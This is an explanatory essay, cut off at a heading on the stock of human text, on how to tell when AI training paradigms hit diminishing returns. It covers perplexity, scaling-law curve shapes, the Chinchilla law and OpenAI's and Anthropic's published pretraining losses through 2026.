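# Diminishing Returns Within an AI Training Paradigm and How to Tell Where They Set In

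## What a training paradigm is and four meanings of diminishing returns

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have improved these models partly by inventing new methods and partly by scaling up methods that already worked, with more computation, more text and more practice on tasks. An input has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less than the one before. People who argue over whether AI training has reached diminishing returns often mean different things by the term and have different stages of training in mind.

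### How a language model is made

Pretraining comes first. The developer sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to random values and then trains the model on a very large body of text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes one step of this process, in which the model gives a probability to each token in a passage, given the tokens before it. A formula turns those probabilities into a loss, which is high when the model predicted the passage badly. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how each weight contributed to the loss, and the weights are adjusted to make the passage more likely. The inputs are text, computation and weights, and the result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet practised solving problems.

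Developers judge a base model by its loss on held-out text, meaning text they kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that a model, having read "I", gives "really" a probability of 5%. After "I really" it gives "like" 20%, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 2%. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

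(−ln 0.05 − ln 0.20 − ln 0.02) / 3 = (3.00 + 1.61 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.84

This number is also called log-perplexity. Its exponential, about 17, is the perplexity, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 4% would score 2.61. Greene uses logarithms to base 2, which turns 2.84 into 4.1 bits per token. This is the least storage the sentence needs when a compression program uses the model's predictions, which is why people often call language models compressors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

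Two models' losses are directly comparable only if the models share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and are tested on the same text. If another model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and the model gives the pair the same joint probability of 2%, the total stays at 8.52 but is divided by four instead of three. The loss drops to 2.13 although the prediction is no better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this dependence on the tokenizer among perplexity's obvious problems. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code because they did not want to assume that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others.

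Post-training follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and then moves to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a coding problem with tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The inputs are now tasks, checkers and computation, and much of the computation goes into producing rollouts. The usual measure of performance is the pass rate, the share of held-out tasks that the model gets right.

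Once people are using the model, its weights no longer change, but a user can still spend more or less computation on a question, for instance by letting the model write a longer chain of thought before it answers. This computation is called inference compute. Developers also put a harness around the model, which is software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a long job. A benchmark then measures the model and harness together, and the score depends on how much inference compute is allowed. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complains that the usual tables of scores ignore how long a model is allowed to think.

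Each measure reflects only its own stage and the stages before it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL at all, though it does help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower pretraining loss either, according to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

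Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve without a lower loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The predictions use the base model's loss and the reasoning model's release date. With loss held fixed, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is unbounded, but could still be arbitrarily capable.

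### Where one paradigm ends and another begins

A training paradigm is a training method that developers can scale by adding more of the same inputs. Next-token pretraining and RL on checkable tasks are two examples. Developers can scale inference compute in a similar way, although this does not train the model.

The word "same" makes the definition hard to apply, because developers rarely add computation without changing anything else. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Willison, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the steady flow of ideas that make training more effective or cheaper, such as a tweak to the model's architecture or a better way of running it on the hardware. Amodei treats these ideas as shifts of the scaling curve, which he distinguishes from movement along the curve and from a change of paradigm. *Anthropic CEO*, a summary on Hugging Face, reports his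 estimate that the shifts bring a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, compared with 1.68-fold in an estimate from 2020. Under this scheme, a new optimiser (the rule that converts errors into changes of the weights) that reaches the same loss with less compute belongs to the old paradigm. Someone who defines a paradigm by its exact recipe would say that the old paradigm had ended and a new one had replaced it.

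Data recipes are harder to classify. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, recounts that from GPT-2 onwards researchers kept the next-token objective and added more text scraped from the web. Later, laboratories designed a curriculum, with general text first and high-quality conversations or code afterwards. The scraped text also needed heavy cleaning. Removing boilerplate and repeated passages cut one well-known collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. The objective stayed the same throughout, but "more data" no longer meant only more scraped text. In Vedder's account, the distinction between pretraining and post-training, the two best-known paradigms, grew out of these curricula, so it began as a difference in which data was used at each stage.

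Training paradigms are also hard to separate when several changes happen at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering improve roughly two to three times faster than those that do not. But it warns that the distinction is not clear-cut, because developers scaled up inference compute, used more RL and had models write out reasoning tokens within the same few months. A faster trend after those changes therefore cannot be attributed to RL alone.

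For questions about returns, training paradigms are probably best distinguished by their learning signal. Predicting the next token of a given text is then one paradigm, and training on rewards for checked answers is another. Changes to the optimiser or data mix count as changes in compute efficiency within a paradigm. Because a fitted curve describes one training recipe and a paradigm contains many, the curve can flatten while the paradigm keeps improving.

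### Three curve shapes

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size. For pretraining the usual choice is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + k / C^α

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E, k and α are constants fitted to the data. The floor E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is not fully predictable. Many words can follow "I really like", and no amount of training can reveal which one a writer chose. The rest, k / C^α, is the reducible loss, and every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion. If α is 0.1, a tenfold increase leaves 79% of the reducible loss.

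Benchmark scores and pass rates often follow a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref)

Here R is the score, R₀ the score at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and b the slope. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. The notes *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls* include Amodei's illustration that a $10 million model might solve 40% of some tasks and a $100 million model 60%. If that line continued, a $1 billion model would solve 80%, a $10 billion model 100%, and a $100 billion model 120%, which is impossible. A straight line can therefore describe only part of the range of a bounded score.

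The sigmoid, or S-curve, has the bound built in. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit it to pass rates in RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is now the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, credits the formula with distinguishing between raising the ceiling and reaching it sooner, which researchers often confuse. A change that increases B can look excellent in a short run but end at the same A.

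The straight line and the sigmoid are easy to mistake for each other. Suppose a sigmoid has a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint at 100 units of compute and B equal to 1. At 10, 100 and 1,000 units, its pass rates are 24.5%, 45% and 65.5%, which lie exactly on a straight line against log compute. At 10,000 units, the line predicts 86% but the sigmoid gives 69.5%. Real data show the same ambiguity. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both formulas fit RL results with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and that the plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most training runs never reach.

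### One series on different axes

The table follows an invented model family that obeys a power law exactly, with E = 1.5, k = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Compute | Loss | Reducible loss | Loss removed since the row above | Loss removed per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.294 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 0.631 | 0.163 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 0.501 | 0.130 | 0.00014 |
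| 10,000 | 1.898 | 0.398 | 0.103 | 0.000011 |

On linear axes, this family appears to have almost stopped improving. The loss drops steeply at first, with 83% of the improvement in the first tenth of the compute range, and is almost flat after that. When the reducible loss is plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the five points lie exactly on a straight line, with no sign of slowing. But calculating the reducible loss requires knowing the floor, E. If an analyst's estimate of E is too low, the line will level off, and if it is too high, the line will steepen, even though the models haven't changed.

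The sigmoid's S shape also depends partly on the choice of axis. When B is 1 or less, the gain per unit of compute is largest at the beginning and falls from there, so the curve has no slow start on a linear compute axis. The slow start appears only on a logarithmic axis, which stretches out the early part of the curve.

When loss is plotted against dates, the curve also depends on the training budget. If a company trains on the same amount of compute for two years, its curve goes flat even though the scaling law is intact. OpenAI plotted its published losses against dates, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that those losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This faster yearly progress could reflect larger runs, better recipes or both, so Raschka asks for the same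 plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

The choice of vertical axis can mislead just as badly. If one model gets 99% of single steps right and its successor gets 99.9%, the gain on a single-step test is only 0.9 points. But if errors are independent, the older model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake, and the newer one has the same chance on a 693-step task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this compounding that short tests can make progress seem to slow when it has not. In its experiments, models were given the knowledge and the plan for a long task, to test only execution. Larger models carried out many more turns correctly, even where small ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. The calculation above overstates the task lengths models can manage, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on in the experiments, partly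 because models made more errors once their earlier errors were in the context. Letting the models think before acting reduced that effect.

### Four claims under one name

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, combines three claims that could each be true without the others. Its subtitle says that scaling laws are breaking down. As evidence, it cites employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic who told reporters that new models were falling short of expectations. It adds that the companies were shifting their attention from pretraining to fine-tuning and multi-step inference.

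The weakest claim is that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. Three training runs at equal intervals of compute would establish it if the second interval brought a smaller gain than the first. Such runs are rarely needed, because every power law of the kind above has this property from the first unit. So does a straight line against log compute, where each extra unit adds a tenth as much once compute has grown tenfold. Optimists and pessimists about scaling can both accept the claim. They disagree about whether developers can keep multiplying the inputs and about what the smaller gains are worth.

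A much stronger claim is that results are worse than the fitted curve predicts (for loss, higher). To show this, a developer has to fit the curve on smaller runs with a fixed recipe and write down the prediction and its margin of error. The large run must then do worse than predicted on the same held-out text, by more than repeated runs normally differ. A single shortfall might still come from a bug or badly chosen settings, so it should persist when the run is repeated with those problems fixed. Employees' disappointment is poor evidence, because they may have hoped for more than the curve predicted.

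A curve can follow its formula and still be close to a ceiling. Establishing this would take measurements from the bend, where each tenfold increase in compute brings a visibly smaller gain, and a formula with a ceiling that predicts later measurements better than one without. A good fit to the middle of the curve is not enough. In the invented example above, the straight line and the sigmoid agree at 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute but are 16.5 points apart at 10,000. Extrapolation is a stricter test, but so far it has covered only a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the fitted compute, and more variable ones in coding and planning. The ceiling must also come from the training rather than the test, since no score can pass 100% however good the model becomes.

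The last claim is that the next dollar buys more outside the paradigm. This can be true even when the paradigm's own curve is holding to its trend. The direct test is to take two copies of a model, spend the same extra sum on further pretraining for one and further RL for the other, and compare them on the same tasks with the same inference compute. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year are weaker evidence, because they show that gains were available outside pretraining but not what those gains cost. Reports that companies have shifted their budgets show what managers believed about the returns. The direct test is complicated by the way the stages build on each other. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for later progress through RL. If that is right, much of the return on a better base model may appear only after the RL that follows, and a comparison made before then would understate the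 value of pretraining.

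## Pretraining: how the loss falls with compute, and the pause of 2023 to 2025

### The Chinchilla law

A developer who plans a pretraining run has to divide the compute between a larger model and more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted a scaling law with both inputs:

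L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A / N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. Training took about the same compute for both models, but Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

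Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) per parameter for each token, so the total compute C is about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. When N and D are balanced to give the lowest loss for a given C, the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.154 with the original constants. Ten to the power −0.154 is 0.70, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

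| Compute (FLOPs) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Loss | Reducible loss | Loss removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.8 billion | 91 billion | 2.329 | 0.639 | – |
| 10^22 | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 2.139 | 0.449 | 0.190 |
| 10^23 | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.005 | 0.315 | 0.134 |
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.911 | 0.221 | 0.094 |
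| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.845 | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.799 | 0.109 | 0.046 |

Each row's reducible loss is the same fraction of the previous row's, so the absolute gain shrinks with each step. The last step in the table takes 10,000 times as much additional compute as the first and removes about a quarter as much loss.

These gains also depend on growing both the model and the training text. If a developer starts from the first row and uses the next two tenfold increases in compute only to enlarge the model, the reducible loss falls to 0.411 instead of 0.315. With the text fixed at 91 billion tokens, no model, however large, can get it below 0.350, because the B / D^b term stays at that value.

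In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the original data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and showed that the published constants fitted them poorly. Refitting the formula gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. The new ones give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model that DeepMind built.

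With the new constants, a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, slightly more than in the table. But the new estimate of the irreducible loss is also higher. It is above the 1.799 in the table's last row, so under the revised law no amount of compute would reach that loss. Two fits to nearly the same data therefore give fairly similar predictions for the next tenfold increase in compute but different estimates of how low the loss can go.

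### How better methods shift the curve

The Chinchilla law describes one training recipe and one collection of text. In the simplest case, a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute. If it doubles compute efficiency, a run with C units of compute reaches the loss that used to take 2C, which cuts the reducible loss by 10% under the original exponent. A better method can also change the exponent or the loss floor, and then its advantage depends on the size of the run.

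Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains for public methods between 2019 and 2025. They took an open model recipe and a public text collection from each year and trained many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOPs per run. Because the training text varied, they thought comparing losses on one fixed dataset would be unfair, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, well below Amodei's estimate of four.

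Those runs used a ten-millionth of the compute in the last row of the table, and Patel and Han give reasons why large runs may differ. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful selection of its text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the research on model design went into making large runs possible by preventing numerical breakdowns or memory shortages, a benefit that can't be measured in experiments with small models.

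Patel and Han also mention that leading developers deliberately train some models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, both for users and during RL. This raises the loss for a given amount of training compute. At 10^24 FLOPs, a model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal tokens has a reducible loss of roughly 0.282 under the Chinchilla law, instead of 0.221. A model with the optimal balance of parameters and tokens would reach 0.282 with about a fifth of the compute. A company can therefore improve its methods for years with little change in its loss, if it takes most of the benefit as cheaper models.

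### The reports of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting smaller gains from larger models than they had hoped. Outsiders could not check these impressions against the models' losses, which were not public.

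Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that year, told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing while the supply of text does not, since there is only one internet.

The argument is compatible with the Chinchilla law still holding. If D stops growing, the law predicts that larger models will run into the limit set by B / D^b. In his talk, Sutskever forecast that an input would run out, whereas the remark to Reuters was about results developers had already seen. People often quote the two as if they were the same claim.

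### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model yet, and many observers thought it confirmed the reports. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, the model most of its customers were using. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on competition mathematics problems, while o3-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length, scored 87%. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

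GPT-4.5's defenders compare it with GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning. GPT-4o scored 9% on the same mathematics problems. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 63%, GPT-4o 38% and o3-mini 15%. We would expect this pattern if pretraining supplies knowledge and RL supplies skill at working through problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o but below the reasoning model o1, which scored 142.5.

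The developers of GPT-4.5 judged it mainly by its loss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*, they preferred loss to task-based benchmarks because they regard pretraining as compression. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among team members, reports that their best held-out text was OpenAI's internal codebase, which could not have appeared in training data taken from the web. The team also described predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. OpenAI had already accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code by fitting a power law with a floor to much smaller runs, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes.

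By the team's convention, a full step in the GPT numbers meant about 100 times as much compute, so the half step to GPT-4.5 meant about ten times as much. A tenfold increase was unlikely to repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so anyone who expected such a leap had reason to be disappointed even if the loss exactly matched the scaling law's prediction. The developers' remarks suggest that it did, but OpenAI has not published its forecast for GPT-4.5, so outsiders could not check until the company released the model's losses in late 2026.

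### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models on the same set of held-out code from the company's codebase. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The table gives some of the values, as reported by overfeed.news and 机器之心.

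| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and considers another burst of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

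The flat stretch provides less evidence than its number of points suggests. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, and o3 differs by only 0.002, as we would expect if OpenAI applied more and more RL to a single base model. Such points show only that OpenAI was not replacing its base model, not what a larger pretraining run would have achieved. The loss did fall with GPT-4.5, which was a larger pretraining run.

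The series also allows a rough check on GPT-4.5, assuming, by the team's convention, that GPT-4 used about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 about ten times that of GPT-4. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If the Chinchilla ratio of 0.70 applied to OpenAI's code, it should have fallen by another 0.056 with GPT-4.5, to about 0.854. The published value is 0.876, so GPT-4.5 achieved roughly 60% of the predicted reduction.

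But a small change in how OpenAI counts tokens would be enough to explain the shortfall. Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the same code into 2.5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.876 per new token equals 0.854 per old token, which is the predicted value. The compute figures are also guesses. The published losses therefore fit about equally well whether GPT-4.5 fell slightly short of the predicted loss or matched it, but they rule out that it gained nothing from its size.

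Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts at a break in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend gave METR a range of roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR left the unreleased model out of the fit. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper, but it would also have made the comparison less fair, because OpenAI's other models are plotted at their release dates, often months after pretraining.

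The loss fell unevenly in the early period, though the overall slope was 0.022 a year. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That was at least half the 2026 pace and may have exceeded it, depending on which release of GPT-3.5 one counts from. The loss then hardly moved for years. The 2026 models look less like a break with all earlier models when compared with the first few months of the series.

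On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses, which fall from 0.313 to 0.225. They were measured on different text, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The next table is calculated from the values in 机器之心.

| Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.029 | 0.025 |
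| Claude Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model (November 2026) | 0.025 | 0.043 |

In the last row, Anthropic's loss appears to fall faster within 2026, but the row compares a released model with one that Anthropic has kept internal. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, while Claude Fable 5.1, released the same month, had 0.248. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the switch to an internal model. METR reached a similar view and, according to Techkoll, added to its post that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason it gave was that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

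Over the whole period, both series fell by a little more than a quarter. This similarity may be a coincidence, since the two sets of text surely have different floors, but it would also fit if OpenAI had spent 2026 making up progress that Anthropic had made more evenly. Either way, the pause of 2023 to 2025 was much more pronounced at OpenAI than at Anthropic, whereas a general limit of pretraining should have affected both.

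### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no new force. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. The date is close to METR's break. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then trained several larger models in quick succession, because its supply of computing hardware had grown in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each, which would leave enough time between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default that other explanations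 have to beat.

The Chinchilla exponent gives a rough way to check whether these ordinary causes are large enough to explain the drop in loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761. It can be used to estimate how much more effective compute (actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) the drop would take. The estimate depends heavily on the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company knows. The drop would take about 17 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, about 63 times if it is 0.6, and about 2,600 times if it is 0.7.

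If OpenAI made its runs ten times larger and applied two years of unused efficiency improvements, its effective compute would rise about 35-fold at the 1.9-fold yearly gain implied by Patel and Han, or 160-fold at Amodei's fourfold gain. That would be ample if the loss floor is 0.5, and possibly enough if it is 0.6. It would fall far short if the floor is 0.7, although Pachocki's interest in losses of 0.68 suggests that OpenAI doesn't believe the floor is that high. A postponed scale-up and stored-up research could therefore plausibly produce the whole drop together.

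It is harder to judge how much of it came from compute alone. Anthropic's figures show that a company can make large gains without enormous runs. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in a single run. Compute would still matter even then, since developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. But OpenAI has published no comparable figure, and its drop may have depended more on larger runs.

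AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on the company's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and that AI probably caused much of the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and METR itself is unsure of the conclusion.

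nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with entries up to late 2026, doubts that AI assistance explains Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores had roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to contribute much to research. Anthropic's scores doubled their pace once as well, in late 2025. If AI assistance had been added to the effect of reasoning models, one might expect the leading models to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace, but each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale RL as OpenAI, only later.

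That dispute is about capability scores, which RL raises directly, so it doesn't settle what happened to pretraining loss. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's steep drop in loss, Anthropic's loss should probably have dropped steeply too, since Anthropic also had strong AI agents in 2026 and METR's evidence for AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic's loss dropped only mildly. The timing also makes this explanation less likely, because a model released in February or March 2026 depends largely on research from 2025 and earlier, when AI agents were weaker. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the later models in the series, and it may well have helped OpenAI find or test some of the methods behind them.

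Finally, the drop may be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this worry about the shape of OpenAI's chart. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that Ord is right, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. With a small dataset, tiny differences such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 are meaningless. The dataset's size is a less convincing explanation for a fall of 0.14, particularly since every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would have shifted all the losses in the same direction.

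A change of tokenizer can't explain the drop either, unless OpenAI made another one recently. The known change came with GPT-4o in 2024, two years before the break. But that change could have made the pause look flatter than it was. If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens, it would have hidden a real improvement of about 0.027 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is more than the first line in METR's fit falls in a year.

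A change in the training text is harder to rule out. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have been emphasizing code more in training, so a model could improve much more on this test than on other text. Ivanov tested the same 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all from after their training data ended. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly affected his results. This makes a large distortion less likely in general, but models that range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters will tend to rank similarly on any text. A company that doubled the code in its training mix could still shift its own curve. The age of the test code also matters. If OpenAI's models wrote part of it, it might be unusually easy to predict for newer models with related training data.

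Kaplan adds, according to 机器之心, that a base model's loss depends on choices near the end of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, as a run finishes. A different schedule, or a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test, can leave the loss higher without harming the model's performance after RL. A change in OpenAI's usual practice could therefore move a point up or down, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if such changes improved several successive models by a total of 0.14.

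The evidence favours a delayed scale-up and two years of accumulated methods as the main causes, though AI assistance may also have contributed to the later models. Artefacts probably affect the size of the break more than whether there is one. The weakest part of this explanation is the claim that OpenAI's earlier large runs failed, which rests on reports and inference. If they did fail, the cause might have been a bug, or the old recipe might have stopped giving the expected returns and OpenAI needed new methods to continue.

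### What a plot against training compute would settle

Plotting the same losses against training FLOPs, as Raschka requested, would help most with this last question. If the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 used similar amounts of compute, their points would cluster, and the pause would turn out to be a pause in scaling. If some used ten times GPT-4's compute without reaching a lower loss, the returns to the recipe of that time had fallen well below the Chinchilla ratio.

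If the 2026 models fall on the line through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger training runs account for the drop in loss. If they fall below it, OpenAI's methods have become more efficient, and the horizontal distance to the old line would show by how much. For example, if the old line reaches 0.761 only at 10^28 FLOPs and OpenAI trained Astra with 10^27, the new methods would need a tenth of the compute to reach the same loss. With enough models at different scales, the plot would also show whether the new methods give a steeper curve or only a lower one.

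For this to work, OpenAI would have to supply more information than 13 pairs of numbers. Each base model should appear once, however many reasoning models the company built on it. The plot should give each model's number of parameters and training tokens, since a small model trained on a lot of text can lie well above the Chinchilla curve by design. It should also include abandoned runs, because a line through the successes alone would make the returns look better than they were. If a larger model wrote some of the training text, the total should include that model's compute. OpenAI should calculate the loss per byte of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer, and measure it on prose as well as code.

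Even such a plot could not separate the effects of human research from those of AI assistance, because both would appear as a gain in efficiency. Separating them would require OpenAI to disclose when its researchers found each new method and what part AI systems played in finding and testing it.

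## Human text: how large the supply is and what repeating it yields

Under the Chinchilla law, a limited supply of text sets a minimum loss that a larger model cannot get below. Suppose the supply ends at 100 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the data term B / D^b is then 0.049, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.74, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.69. Each tenfold increase in model size still removes 54% of the model-size term, so the loss keeps falling for a while before it levels off near 1.74. An analyst who fitted a power law in compute alone to such runs would take 1.74 for the irreducible loss, and would wrongly attribute the extra 0.05 to language itself rather than to the shortage of text.

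Doubling the stock of human text removes only 18% of the data term, so the size of the stock matters less than one might expect. But the term doesn't shrink if the stock doesn't grow.

### Estimates of the stock

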